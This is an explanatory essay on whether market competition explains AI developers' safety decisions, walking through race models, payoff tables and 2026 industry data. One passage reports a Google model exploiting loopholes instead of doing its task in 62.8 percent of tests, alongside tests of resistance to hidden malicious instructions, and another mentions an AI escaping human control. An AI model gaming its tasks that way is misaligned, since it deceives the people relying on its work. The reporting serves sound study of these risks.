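# Does market competition explain AI developers' safety decisions and what governments do about them?

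## What needs explaining and what an economic explanation claims

Companies that build advanced AI decide how long to test a model before they sell it, whom they sell it to, and whether to keep training a stronger one while its safeguards are unfinished. Governments decide whether to buy from these companies, coerce them, regulate them or leave them alone. An economic explanation starts from the gains and losses the parties face rather than from their character. Its best-known conclusion is that competition makes AI companies less careful than they would prefer to be. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They wrote that careful development takes time and money, and that a company that may lose first place to a rival has less reason to invest in it. They assumed that companies care only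 about profit, which they did not find plausible but used as a kind of worst case.

### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading by outside experts, covers these three companies and six competitors: Meta, xAI (Elon Musk's company, now also called SpaceXAI), Mistral in France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China.

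Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling access to their models, while Google and Meta can also draw on older businesses. Anthropic charges customers by how much they use, and five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). OpenAI also sells usage, as well as subscriptions and, since February 2026, advertising. Around 100 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users are paying subscribers, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). In the third quarter Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. The gap is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue and OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. Rivals also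 do business with each other. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

### Safety decisions

A safety decision is a developer's choice about testing, safeguards, release, pausing training or permitted uses that trades speed or revenue against risk. Computing power makes the trade easy to see. The same chips can serve customers, train a stronger model or run safety research, and an hour given to one use takes an hour from the others. The main kinds of safety decision are these:

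- A published safety framework ties safeguards to measured danger. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "critical" for cybersecurity risk and therefore widened its monitoring and tightened its filters, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).
- Testing before release looks for dangerous abilities. OpenAI measured how well GPT-6.2 Astra finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, as *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) recounts.
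- Restricted release keeps some abilities for selected users. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives verified security specialists tools with fewer restrictions than the public gets.
- Paused training holds back the next model. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new one over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).
- Refused use gives up a sale. Askell and colleagues cite a company that will not build a facial recognition system because it may undermine civil liberties.

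Ordinary business sense is enough to explain a safeguard that customers gladly pay for, because it costs the developer nothing. A speech costs nothing either, and an endorsement becomes a safety decision only when somebody gives up time or money for it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI capability more slowly than would be possible. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists new products from both Anthropic and OpenAI on 7 October, though product launches do not prove that research went on at full speed.

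### Competitive pressure and the prisoner's dilemma

Competitive pressure is the loss a developer expects if it is more careful than its rivals. In the standard example, given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to one that does not. Customers seem to move quickly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from more than 140 percent to around 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI regained momentum with new models and lower prices. No evidence links that shift to caution at Anthropic, but it suggests how quickly a developer's competitive position can weaken.

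The economic argument relies on two more concepts. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party that causes it. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 recall of Volkswagen cars, since a faulty brake endangers pedestrians who never bought the car. In AI development, the hazard externality is the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others, and that the developer therefore does not take into account. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. It may be an outcome that no one likes.

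Suppose two developers, A and B, face the following payoffs, which are invented for illustration. Each earns 2 for staying in business, and the faster one earns an extra 8 for arriving first. If they are equally fast, each has an even chance of the 8, which is worth 4 on average. Each developer that chooses speed over care adds a risk of disaster that lowers A's and B's payoffs by an average of 3 each.

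| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| A is fast | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by being careful too and 7 by being fast (2 plus 8, minus 3). If B is fast, A gets −1 by being careful and 0 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose speed and get 0, when they would each have got 6 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer sentences than if both had kept silent.

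Whatever B does, switching to speed gains A 4 more from the prize and loses it 3 through added danger. B also loses 3 from that danger, but A doesn't count B's loss when deciding. If the loss were 5 instead of 3, switching would leave A worse off, and both developers would stay careful while competing for the same prize. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a verbal argument. It says competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Formal race models extend the four-cell table to many developers and finer choices.

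The table leaves out everyone outside the two companies. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once, could raise A and B from 0 to 6 and still be too lax for everyone else. The economist Gan (2026) acknowledges in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the paper's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and leaves out consumers and any losses beyond the developers' own stakes.

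### What competitive pressure is not

The number of firms may be one cause of pressure. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. But the number of firms does not measure the pressure. In Gan's example, labs publish every capability finding immediately, so none can get ahead, and ten labs put no more pressure on one another than two would.

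A large prize does not create pressure by itself either. If a lottery awarded the 8 in the table without regard to speed, neither developer would gain by hurrying. The pressure depends on how much speed improves a developer's odds of winning. In the table, a careful developer facing a fast one gives up an even chance of the prize, worth 4, and that 4 is the competitive pressure.

Discussions of market competition often mix in rivalry between states. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a definition of competitive dynamics that covers both developers and "state-like actors". The *International AI Safety Report* also describes competition between states, in which a country may hesitate over safety measures that slow its own industry if it thinks other countries will not adopt them. The difference matters because a government has no customers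 to lose, though it may fear military or economic weakness. A government can also bind all its own developers with one law, which no company can do. An American law could relieve OpenAI of pressure from Anthropic, but both companies would still face competition from Alibaba.

### Three separate questions

"Does competition explain AI safety?" runs together three questions that need different evidence:

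1. Does competition explain the general level of safety effort?
2. Does it explain differences between developers, and changes over time?
3. Does it explain what governments do?

Outside graders give AI companies low marks for safety overall. No company earned better than a C+ in the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Competition may be the reason, but a monopolist would also have reasons to skimp on safety. It too would ignore harm to outsiders, and its customers would not pay extra for a safer system because they would find it just as hard to judge how safe a complex AI system is, a difficulty that Askell and colleagues stress. To attribute weak safety efforts to competition, one has to show that the same companies would have done more without it.

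Even if somebody showed exactly that, the differences between developers would remain. On the index's four-point scale, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received Fs. A pressure that affects all of them equally cannot produce such a spread. If competition halves every safety budget, a company that would have spent 20 spends 10, and one that would have spent 4 spends 2. Competition explains the halving, but not why one company spends five times as much as the other. Some of the measured spread may also reflect disclosure, because the three companies with Fs were among four that did not answer the graders' survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The order also changes with the measure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises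 tests by the startup Gray Swan, in which two of Google's models resisted hidden malicious instructions best. A third Google model exploited loopholes instead of doing its task at a rate of 62.8 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The missing cause may itself be economic. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models business customers who bear costs when a model is unsafe and will therefore pay more for a safer one, so a developer with many such customers has a commercial reason to make its models safer. The cause may instead be the developer's purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a stock market listing, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads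 the same filing as a refusal to slow down alone. A purpose can lead a developer to act differently from its rivals, while competition limits how far it acts on that purpose.

Changes over time raise a similar difficulty for competitive explanations. Axios reported in July 2026 that AI companies were retreating from their safety pledges. The companies were already competing when they made those pledges, so an explanation based on competition has to include something that changed afterward, such as a closer rival or a more lucrative market.

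Explaining government decisions requires a further step. Proof that competition makes developers careless would give a government a reason to act, but it would not show that the government will act, because governments leave many known problems alone.

### What a model explains and what it takes as given

Economists call something exogenous when they take it as given, and endogenous when their model explains it. In the table, the developers' choices are endogenous, while the prize, the danger and the number of developers are exogenous. Other models divide these differently. Gan lets each lab choose how much computing power goes into capability research but fixes the share for safety research at 5 percent.

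If a law fined any developer in the table 2 for choosing speed, the gain of 1 from speeding up would become a loss of 1. Both developers would then choose to be careful, neither would pay the fine, and each would end with 6 instead of 0. We can therefore use the table to predict what the law would do and to show why both developers would have a reason to welcome it. Bueno de Mesquita reasons the same way about real calls for regulation. He thinks they need not be acts of public-minded restraint, since common constraints relieve a firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety. But the table doesn't explain why the law would pass, because it doesn't include legislators.

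Published models also leave governments' choices unexplained. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines raise safety investment but cut profits and might slow adoption, while subsidies raise both safety investment and profits at the regulator's expense. A regulator would have to weigh slower adoption against public spending, and the model does not explain which policy it would choose. Gan examines the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan's model predicts that it will not slow developers, because the reward for going faster stays the same. The model takes the accord's text as given, so it does not explain why the White House settled for an accord without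 penalties.

A theory that explained such decisions, rather than taking them as given, would need to include the incentives of officials and legislators, such as votes, campaign money, jobs at home and fear of a foreign rival. Understanding AI reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, in an election in which many candidates ran against data centres, and predicts that AI regulation will rank near the top of their agenda in January. A race model could help estimate how developers would respond to whatever Congress passes, but an explanation of the vote itself would have to start with the data centres and the people who live near them.

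## How a race for first place lowers safety

A race model is a mathematical model in which rivals choose between speed and safety and benefit from finishing first. The table for developers A and B is a very small example. Larger models add more firms, leads and arrival dates, but the basic argument still has five premises, each open to dispute: finishing first brings a reward, safety slows development, the danger falls on everyone, each developer maximises its own payoff, and no rule binds them all. When all five hold, each developer has a reason to be less careful than it would like the whole group to be.

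### The premises and the objections to them

Theorists usually take the prize to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work. If its first owner could dominate every rival, second place would be worth almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), written mainly with powerful nations in mind, argues that such complete dominance is doubtful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) goes further and shows that firms can benefit from waiting. They may hold back so that they can learn from what happens when a rival launches a risky technology. The same model also produces premature launches when moving first brings an advantage. How hard firms race therefore depends on how much a latecomer can still earn. A latecomer can seemingly still earn a lot in today's market, since OpenAI regained momentum against Anthropic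 within a single quarter of 2026. But developers who expect AGI to end this back-and-forth may still race for it.

*To regulate or not* (2019) gives the plainest version of the premise that safety slows developers down. In its model, safe developers pay a cost that unsafe ones avoid, and they also move more slowly. The main objection is that safety can earn money. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, divides the market for AI into business customers, consumers, governments and developers' own internal use, and concludes that demand for safety and security differs between them. The objection weakens the premise for dangers that customers can see and that would hurt them, but does little to weaken it for dangers to other people.

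Models of the race differ on who bears the risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this implies the disaster hits all teams equally. In *To regulate or not*, only the developer that ignored precautions bears the risk. That developer counts the whole loss when it decides, so the hazard externality disappears. Lawsuits and departing customers are losses of this personal kind, while an AI system that escaped human control would threaten everyone. The race argument is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for everyday failures.

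Developers may also care about more than profit, as Anthropic's legal duty suggests, but good intentions can speed up the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer believes its safeguards are better than its rivals' and that the world is therefore safer if it arrives first. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A developer that cared about everyone's losses would stop racing only if it also thought its rivals were about as safe as itself.

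Rivals may be able to slow down without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that share a risk of disaster. According to Gan's summary, the firms will not race forever if the risk is high, but a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

### How a lead buys safety

Armstrong and colleagues published their model as an Oxford technical report in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

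A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model also fits a company that doesn't hate its rivals and only wants money. Its e is the share of the value it loses when a rival succeeds first.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The paper states the result briefly, but it takes only a few lines to derive:

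1. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
2. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is almost s − Δ.
3. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e). That simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing first place, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

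With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The runner-up gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That beats the 0.25 it would get by losing, so it would overtake, and the winning AI would be less safe than if the leader had stayed at 0.4. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader could be completely safe.

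Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by exactly 1, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the most a team could gain by being less careful. Nobody has measured such a quantity for real developers. Still, the formula implies that when a rival catches up, the leader becomes less careful, even if the leader's managers, beliefs and goals stay the same. This could explain why some developers make safety pledges while comfortably ahead and weaken them later. Testing that would require knowing the size of each developer's lead when it made its pledge and when it changed it.

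More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know least about capabilities, including their own. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, and 67 percent if both teams know both. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to choose one level of precaution for all cases. Frontier developers today are nearer to full knowledge, because outside testers publish rankings of their models, although rankings of released models are a poor guide to what a developer is still training.

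### More firms, and a prize not worth winning

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams cannot use resources to increase their capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets firms move resources from safety to speed. Firms favor speed more when they have more rivals, even if a fixed pool of resources is divided among them. AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

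A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, firms cut safety so far that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win.

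The paper offers this as a reason why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while spending billions on development. This explanation fits their behaviour, but so does the simpler one that they think the risk is real but outweighed by the likely benefits. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the executives would prefer that nobody built AGI.

More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. Limiting chips could therefore reduce safety in a market with two or three developers and improve it in a crowded one. Nobody knows whether the present industry is above or below the critical size.

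The claim that a second developer makes AI development more dangerous is better supported than the claim that each further developer adds more danger. Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), analyses players whose unsafe activity threatens everyone's survival once it passes an unknown threshold. It finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that additional players make the race less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually add risk, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only a weak team takes large risks, and with many teams the winner is seldom weak.

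### The suicide region

Tan reaches the conclusion about negative expected value by a different argument. In Tan's model, two players can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy, the leader, pays the cost of deployment and, if the system is safe, collects the prize. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer the same loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that deployment costs 8, the prize is worth 20, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is (0.8 × 20) − (0.2 × 100) − 8 = −12. The follower gets no prize but still faces the risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −20. Both players lose on average, but leading is better than following. If each player instead loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, the leader's expected payoff is −192 and the follower's is −200. Leading is still better by 8, because both players face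 the same expected loss from catastrophe.

In this example, leading is better than following whenever the prize is worth more than 10, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only when the prize is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, the region runs from 10 to 260. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region without slowing the race.

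By the same reasoning, Tan predicts that "warning shots", serious accidents that fall short of ending civilisation, will not deter developers. A warning shot may convince both players that a catastrophe would cost more than they had thought, but that cost cancels out. The accident may even speed them up. If a player in the example thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 percent, leading prevents an expected loss of 5, and the prize at which it will deploy falls from 10 to 3.75. Tan allows one exception, an accident severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by imposing liability or making the winner share the prize.

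This may not carry over to companies, for several reasons. The sums compare leading with following, so they assume that somebody is about to deploy. If neither player deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −12 or −20. Tan acknowledges this and models a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. The two players are also states. Tan has the United States and China in mind and assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, an outcome that few companies in a market with several suppliers can expect. Tan also places the current race inside the suicide region without estimating the prize or the loss.

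Tan assumes that more time for research makes a system safer. If a player that waits gives its rival that time, the size of the disaster no longer cancels out and can change the player's choice. Suppose the rival eventually deploys a system that is 85 percent likely to be safe. If a catastrophe has a payoff of −1,000, the player expects −150 by waiting and −192 by deploying now, so it waits. If the payoff is −100, it expects −15 by waiting and −12 by deploying now, so it deploys.

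The forecast about warning shots has a similar weakness. An accident usually happens at one company, which may face lawsuits and lose customers. Only the leader bears those costs, so they do not cancel out. In the example, a private penalty of 20 for an unsafe system would raise the prize needed for deployment from 10 to 15. Tan's argument covers the case where everyone learns about the danger from an accident and no particular developer bears extra costs.

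### How fast three developers race

Gan's model of the race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research throughout the period. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them stood to earn.

Delay reduces danger in this model because safety knowledge accumulates. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64 percent. Delay also adds danger, because the developer spends longer at each stage with an AI model that may already be dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay. A V of 1 percent means that the month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01, which is about one percentage point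 of catastrophe probability when the total risk is small.

A developer's hurdle is the minimum value a month of delay must have for the developer to accept it. Gan derives the hurdle in three steps for N equal developers.

Each developer runs one of N systems, so a developer that arrives a month earlier adds V/N to the industry's hazard. That hazard threatens every developer's earnings, but each developer considers only the threat to its own.

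A developer that arrives a month earlier is paid sooner, which is worth a fraction r of its expected earnings, where r is the monthly discount rate. It is also more likely to win the prize, which is worth a further κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected earnings. Here N is the number of developers, and Gan writes κ for the sensitivity of the contest to a head start and π for the prize's share of everything the developers stand to earn.

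**The balance.** In equilibrium the cost of hurrying equals the gain, so V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a one-month head start over two level rivals raises a developer's chance of the prize from 33 to about 35 percent. That increase is worth 2.5 percent of the developer's expected earnings, ten times what it gains from being paid a month sooner. The hurdle is 3 × 0.25 percent plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that, the hazard externality for 0.50 and the contest for 7.5.

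Under a common rule, all the developers arrive at the same time, so none can improve its odds of coming first. The rule also takes account of the danger to all of them. Discounting is then the only reason left to avoid delay, so a month of delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 percent of hazard. A racing developer will refuse a month of delay that removes 5 percent, which is twenty times what the three would require together.

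In the race, each developer puts half of its computing power into capability research. Takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under the common rule, the research share is 0.06 percent, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. Computing power doubles every six months, so even a small share eventually becomes a large amount, which keeps takeoff from lasting longer. If the rule could delay arrival by only 12 months, the risk would fall to 47 percent.

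### How much of this is due to competition

The race differs from the common rule in two ways, the contest and the hazard externality, and Gan removes them one at a time. To remove the contest, Gan awards the prize by lottery, regardless of arrival dates. When Gan removes the hazard externality instead, developers still compete for the prize, but each one counts the full danger that its own research creates.

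| | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share, percent | Catastrophe probability, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Race without the hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1 | 33 |
| Race without the contest | 0.75 | 0.33 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 |

Risk is 69 percentage points higher under the race than under the common rule. If Gan removes the contest first, risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

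The order matters so much because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts one third of the danger needs only a third as much private gain to justify the same speed. Saying that competition causes 91 percent of the extra risk is therefore misleading, because competition adds most of its risk when developers also ignore the harm they do to one another.

Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it is an assumption, not an estimate. When Gan refits the model to a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the hurdle in the race is 1.7 percent a month. The contest then explains 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20 percent if second, and 44 percent on average. At this lower risk, the hazard externality therefore accounts for most of the excess risk on average. Competition for first place explains most of the excess risk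 only if the technology is very dangerous to begin with.

Adding developers raises the hurdle, from 5.0 percent a month for two to 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. The research share rises from 11 percent to 50 and then to 95, the model's maximum. But Gan gets this result by assuming that each new developer creates a smaller part of a fixed total danger. If every developer instead adds its own full danger, research shares can fall as the number of developers grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

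### What one developer's restraint achieves

If one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level a common rule would set, the other two slow down from 50 to 35 percent. Catastrophe risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A milder cut by one developer achieves a similar share of the reduction that would result if all three made it. If one developer goes down to 10 percent, risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

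One developer's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is a large reduction. But that developer gives up most of its chance of the prize, while all three benefit from the lower risk. A voluntary pledge by all three would have the same incentive problem, since each could gain by speeding up again while the others kept their word.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, as UChicago Harris describes it, when one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one developer holds back this far. But if one developer makes only a small cut, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each developer earns anyway, and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary, where a small cut by one developer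 has no effect on the others. Nobody has measured the ratio of the prize to these earnings, so it is unclear how real rivals would respond to a small cut.

### What the calculation takes as given

Gan calculates the figure of 8.3 percent from the assumption that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, not from a measurement of competitive pressure. Given the model's other assumptions, a month of delay is then worth 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality explain 0.75 of this. Gan chooses κ so that the contest supplies the rest, without using data on customers, market shares or profits. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce a race of the assumed speed.

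The results depend heavily on κ. If κ is half as large, developers put 8 percent of their computing power into research, takeoff lasts 29 months and the risk is 49 percent. If it is twice as large, they put in 95 percent, takeoff lasts under 15 months and the risk is 81 percent. For some inputs, such as a takeoff shorter than about 13 months or a full-speed risk below about 12 percent, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed race. In the low-risk case, discounting and the hazard externality would push developers past the assumed speed even without the contest.

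The race model also takes safety effort as an input, fixed at 5 percent of computing power. If developers could choose this share, they would move computing power from serving customers to safety, because the model gives them no income from customers during takeoff. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), lets the safety share vary and finds that the best plan does more of its safety work early, relative to serving customers.

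Gan tests what happens when an outside authority raises the safety share to 25 percent. Developers respond by racing harder, putting 75 percent of their computing power into research, but risk still falls from 75 to 54 percent. This suggests that faster research can offset part of a safety improvement. The test doesn't explain why a developer would choose a safety share of 5 or 25 percent in the first place.

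Gan's model covers only one of developers' safety decisions, pacing. Given its inputs, it explains why rivals would go faster than they would if they chose a pace together. It has no variable for how long a developer tests a model before release, which customers get the most dangerous abilities or which uses the developer refuses. Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive a level of safety from competition, but they represent all precautions with a single quantity. In their models, a developer that tests thoroughly and releases quickly would get the same score as one that tests little and releases slowly.

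## When competing developers choose safety

Even a developer that cares only about profit may slow down if it expects its rival to do the same, or if its customers will pay for a safer product. The table for developers A and B showed a different case, in which each did better by moving fast whatever the other did.

### One market, two equilibria

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, but above it a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's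 progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β.

Pacing here means advancing no faster than the threshold. Whether the firms will do so depends on how the hazard rate, roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time, compares with two cutoffs:

- (1 − g)(α − β) is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets if both race instead of pacing.
- (1 − g)α is the extra growth that a leading firm gives up if it paces alone while its rival races regardless.

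If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, joint pacing breaks down because either firm would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not. The middle range exists because each firm's progress hurts the other, and its width is (1 − g)β, which would be zero if β were 0.

In the paper's example, the hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle range. For each unit of profit it now earns, a firm can expect 0.40 if both firms pace from level positions and 0.345 if both race. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and holds to the threshold while its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, the leader gets about 0.370, which is more than it would get by racing. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340 and would have done better to race from the start. The market and the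 danger are the same in both cases, so the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

In this model, a higher hazard favours pacing because only the leader's capability creates the danger, and a leader that holds back removes it for both firms. Tan's players could not escape the danger by waiting. Patience and faster safety research also favour pacing.

The threat of a race can keep firms from racing. Both firms pace until one of them races, after which both race forever. This works in the middle range as long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, because carrying out the threat is then in each firm's interest.

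The firms' choice depends on where they start. Capabilities that already exceed the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so firms far beyond it face a long and risky wait for safety to catch up. They may prefer to keep racing even when they would have paced from a safer start. Unlike real developers, the firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold lies. In practice, two careful developers could disagree about whether they had already crossed it.

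### Seeing and trusting a rival

To show how hidden capabilities weaken pacing, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed delay before a new capability becomes visible, starts to earn money and creates danger. A firm that abandons pacing can race undetected during that delay and keep the lead it builds.

With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing survives a delay of up to about 0.61, where 1 is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.6, it survives a delay of only up to about 0.09. At hazards above the upper cutoff, it survives any delay. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the danger is moderate. The paper suggests that firms could gain by admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders such as the testing organisation METR who track a company's internal progress, because this would shorten the delay.

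But greater visibility does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that cannot restart development once they stop. The danger comes only from new development, not from using existing technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

A firm keeps going as long as the rate at which further progress raises its profit exceeds the hazard. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially. If the firms split the market evenly whatever their capabilities, progress raises profit at a rate of 0.3, and both stop at time 1.0, when the hazard reaches 0.3. If capability also wins market share, progress raises profit at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are equally capable, and the last firm stops between times 1.9 and 3.5. Competition exposes the firms to much more danger, but they still stop. By time 3.5, a firm that sees its rival stop has no reason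 to continue, so either firm can end the race by stopping first.

This reasoning holds only if each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival continues, and racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium.

It also requires trust. In another version, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. Suppose a firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the reasonable type. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the outcome depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive:

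| Average delay before a rival learns of a stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| 3 units of time | Both reasonable firms stop at once, or both race to disaster |
| 1 unit | Racing to disaster only |
| Half a unit | Stopping first pays, so racing forever is not an equilibrium |

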